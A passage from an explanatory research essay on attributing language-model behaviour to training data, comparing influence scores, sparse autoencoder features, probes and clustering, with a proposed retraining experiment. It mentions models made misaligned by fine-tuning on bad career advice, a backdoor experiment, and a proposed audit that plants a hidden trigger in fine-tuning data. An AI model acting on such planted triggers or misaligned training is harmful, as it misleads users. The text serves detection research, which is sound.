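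The results for facts may also be very noisy. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right. But its accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so it must have got about 158 others right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can help with other questions where that name was a plausible wrong answer. Chance could also explain some of the differences, because they trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders. If so, some of the 261 facts didn't depend on the removed sentences, and even a perfect attribution method would score below 100%.

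### Removing shared wording without features

Subtracting the influence on a wrong version is already a way to reduce the effect of wording without an SAE. In the notation used earlier, and ignoring the rescaling that Sindlinger and colleagues apply to gradients, the score is

$$-\big(\nabla\varphi(s^+) - \nabla\varphi(s^-)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the wrong one. Whatever the two gradients have in common cancels. For "anymore" and "himself", this subtraction was essential. For the other grammatical properties and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking. The method needs a suitable wrong version, which is easy to write for grammar but harder for a trait such as sycophancy.

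Averaging over many queries is another option. Suppose the gradient of query $i$ is $b + w_i$, where $b$ comes from the behaviour we care about and $w_i$ from the wording of that query. The average over $n$ queries is

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$$

If the $w_i$ point in unrelated directions, the length of the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each $w_i$ is five times as long as $b$, wording dominates when there is only one query, but with 100 queries the second term is half as long as $b$. Averaging doesn't remove wording that all the queries share. If every query asks for advice, the average will still favour training examples that give advice. Subtracting the gradients of well-behaved answers to the same questions would also remove much of this shared wording. The study of bad career advice did something similar by weighting answers according to how aligned they were.

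No study seems to measure how wording bias changes with the number of queries. The closest evidence comes from Sindlinger and colleagues. In most of their experiments, sentences with the chosen property had a higher average influence score than other sentences, even where the individual top-ten lists were poor. This is encouraging, but they didn't rank the training data by its influence on an averaged query.

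A feature query can still favour training examples whose wording is similar to the test text. In the simplified derivation of Concept Influence, a training example's score is proportional to $h_q^\top h_z$, the similarity between the model's internal inputs on the test text and on the training example. Changing the direction $v$ doesn't affect this factor. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which both pretrained and instruction-tuned models represent a sentence as more similar to one with the same words and a different meaning than to a paraphrase. If the feature responds to only one word, as many features in untrained networks do, the query itself is also about wording.

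### Does a feature predict retraining better?

Dividing an example's influence among features can't improve predictions of the effect of removing the whole example. If the features' shares are 5 and −2, the prediction is still based on their sum, 3. Features can help only if they change the query, as in Concept Influence, or if we change just part of the example.

An accurate attribution for a feature can be a poor guide to which training examples to remove. When the feature is the query, the score predicts the feature's activation, but we usually want to predict behaviour. Suppose that, across many retrained models, the scores correlate with the activation at 0.6, and the activation correlates with the behaviour at 0.5. If nothing else links the scores to the behaviour, they correlate with it at $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Scores from a less accurate method that targets the behaviour directly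 would be more useful if they correlated with it at 0.4.

The filtering experiments by Kowal and colleagues are the best evidence that using a concept can improve the attribution query. Filtering with their concept direction generally worked better than filtering with the ordinary loss on test answers chosen in the same way, so the direction probably removed something that averaging over those answers did not. But the direction was a persona vector, which doesn't require an SAE.

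The best evidence on changing part of an example comes from images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, scored each pixel of a training image by how much it affected the image's influence on a test image. They then kept only the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model on the result for one step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was no longer clear when they kept 70%.

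This test changes the *training* example, unlike the tests of SAE features by Yu and colleagues. However, random pixels are a weak comparison if the high-scoring pixels form recognisable parts of an object. Pixels chosen for a different test image would be a better comparison.

Bacha and George also give an example where the cause of an error isn't visible in the test image. They added a red square to training images of sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard map of the important pixels in a misclassified test image highlighted the sheep, while the map for an influential training image highlighted the square. Someone looking at the ranked training images might have noticed a bright red square anyway, so the pixel map would be more useful for a less obvious shortcut. Bacha and George hope to extend the method from pixels to concepts.

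### Is the SAE better than a probe?

If an analyst already knows which concept matters, they can fit a probe or compute a persona vector. Two large comparisons from 2025 suggest that an SAE feature is often a worse choice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise both comparisons in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, an ICML position paper.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features didn't outperform those that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly, even when training examples were scarce, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

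In the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE. To steer the model, the researchers increased the SAE feature that best predicted the concept's presence, but prompting and fine-tuning both worked better. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

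Peng and colleagues offer a reason for the detection results. The SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack, and the reconstruction error shows that the features lose some. SAEs could in principle make a concept easier to learn from a few examples, but that advantage didn't appear in the comparison with scarce data. The SAEs may also have had too few active features per token, a common problem according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

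The steering result depends on how researchers choose the feature, because a feature that detects a concept may have little effect on the output. In a later paper cited by Peng and colleagues, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) state in the title that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". Peng and colleagues also cite increasingly positive results from other work on known concepts, including one on removing concepts from image generators. So the case against SAEs is weaker than it looked in early 2025, but these results don't show that an SAE feature is the best query for attribution.

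None of these comparisons measured attribution. The steering results are more relevant because an attribution query should track something that affects the model's behaviour. A probe can detect a concept perfectly even if its direction has no effect on that behaviour.

### Concepts nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues mainly argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know beforehand which concept they are looking for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts to search.

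One of their examples is a study by Movva and others, which looked for properties of news headlines that predict reader engagement. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, then picked the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Two of the position paper's lead authors also worked on similar SAE research, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

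An unreliable feature does less damage here because researchers can check its concept directly. Once they get a concept from a feature, such as "questions about how to do something", they can label the headlines for that concept and stop using the feature. But they can't use this check to find a concept that the SAE missed.

An analyst could use an SAE to suggest a concept, then fit a probe to labelled examples of that concept and use the probe as the attribution query. The SAE would be helpful even if the probe gave better scores. The analyst would need to check the suggestion on separate data, because a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 164 of 16,384 features by chance.

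Movva and colleagues also used SAEs to search human preference data, which developers use to train chatbots. They found that people sometimes preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. This shows that SAEs can reveal unexpected patterns in training data, but not that a model learned them. The backdoor experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes closer to showing that a model learned such a pattern, but it included no comparison with ordinary influence scores.

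### Features as labels for ranked examples

A more modest use of features is to describe examples that another method has already ranked. In the preprint *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) did this for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes answers and learns from a reward. They scored each answer by how well its gradient agreed with the average gradient from a set of good solutions, then discarded answers with negative scores and gave more weight to those with higher scores.

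This improved most of the results. For example, when the most common of eight answers was used, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 70.7% with ordinary PPO to 74.8%. In tests on a smaller model, discarding half of the answers at random worked less well. The method is example-level attribution with an averaged query and does not use the SAE.

To describe the answers with positive and negative influence, Shu, Zhang and Hullman trained a 32-feature SAE on embeddings of answers by Qwen 2.5 3B. About five features were active per answer. GPT-5 labelled each feature from the 15 answers that activated it most strongly. The features most often active on answers with positive influence included setting up an equation and multiplying quantities step by step. Those most often active on answers with negative influence included confusing a part with the whole and repeatedly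 giving the answer "1".

These labels are easy to understand, but some don't distinguish the groups well. One label for positive influence mentions a final line in a particular format, which the prompt required in every answer. One for negative influence describes short, clear calculations and mentions no error. The preprint lists the features without their frequencies in each group and doesn't report a test of the labels on other answers.

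The researchers also described the groups without an SAE. They read a sample of answers with correct results, identified three kinds of flawed reasoning, and had GPT-4o look for them in the rest. Among Qwen's correct answers to mathematics problems, 26% of those with negative influence skipped important steps, compared with 13% of those with positive influence. This description is at least as informative as the SAE labels, and it includes the size of the difference.

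Clustering would have been another obvious comparison. A method such as k-means could divide the same embeddings into 32 groups, and GPT-5 could label the 15 answers closest to the centre of each. An SAE's one real advantage is that an answer can have several features but belongs to only one cluster. Ten features can represent ten independent yes-or-no properties, but giving each combination its own cluster would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ clusters. This matters if answers combine properties freely, such as when some use algebra, some misread percentages and some do both. If most answers fall into a few distinct types, clusters may be just as good and simpler to explain.

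Readers can also easily mistake a short label for a complete explanation. Suppose a ranking selects 1,000 answers, and the label "confuses parts and wholes" fits 600 of them but also fits 2,400 others. Then 80% of the answers the label fits are outside the ranking. To test whether the label describes the cause, researchers would have to compare the effect of removing all 3,000 answers it fits with the effects of removing 3,000 random answers and of removing the original 1,000.

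### An experiment to compare them

A fair comparison would use the same behaviour, model and amount of retraining for every method. The bad career advice dataset would be a good choice, since every example in it is harmful. Each method would select a tenth of the examples, and researchers would fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each selection.

| Method | How it selects examples | What the comparison tests |
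|---|---|---|
| Averaged influence | Influence on many misaligned answers, minus influence on well-behaved answers | Whether averaging and subtraction are enough |
| SAE feature | Influence on the feature's value before the threshold | Whether a learned feature improves the selection |
| Probe | Influence along a direction fitted to the same answers | Whether the SAE is better than a simpler direction |
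| Random direction | Influence along a random direction | Whether almost any direction would work |
| Embedding clusters | Groups of similar examples with the highest averaged influence | Whether grouping similar texts is enough |

The methods should use the same test answers, layer and curvature estimate, and the outcome measured should be the share of misaligned answers rather than any feature's activation. A sixth selection, made at random, would provide a baseline. Including more than one kind of example-level method would also be sensible, since *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind may give an incomplete view of how data affect a model.

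Reversing a random direction also reverses its ranking, so researchers would have to use the labelled answers to decide which way it should point. If they choose the best SAE feature out of 16,384, they should also choose the best of 16,384 random directions by the same rule. Otherwise the SAE feature could score higher just because it was picked from more candidates. They should make both choices on questions not used for the final test.

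The number of retraining runs also limits how small a difference between methods can be detected. If the share of misaligned answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, 12 runs per method give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two methods. That is enough to detect a 5-point difference, but detecting a 1-point difference would take about 128 runs per method. Larger effects take fewer runs to detect, so training on the selected tenth is better than removing it. In the earlier study, training on the most influential tenth shifted misalignment about four times as far as removing the most influential fifth did.

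Running each of six selections 12 times would require 72 short fine-tuning runs. Similar tests in pretraining can take much more compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to check attribution by retraining.

If the SAE feature and the probe did equally well and both beat averaged influence, a concept would be a useful query, but the SAE would be unnecessary for a known concept. If averaged influence did as well as either, features would add at most a description. The clearest evidence for the SAE feature would be that it beat both the probe and the best random direction.

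Testing discovery would require a different experiment, because the researchers in this one already know they are looking for misalignment. One team could plant an unexpected cause in the fine-tuning data, such as examples that recommend a particular bank whenever a question mentions the weather. Analysts who know only that the model sometimes behaves oddly would then have a fixed time to look for the cause using a ranked list, embedding clusters or SAE features. Each analyst would write one sentence describing the cause, and the first team would remove the examples that fit it, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. Some analysts should receive data with no planted cause, to show how often each method leads people to find one that isn't there.
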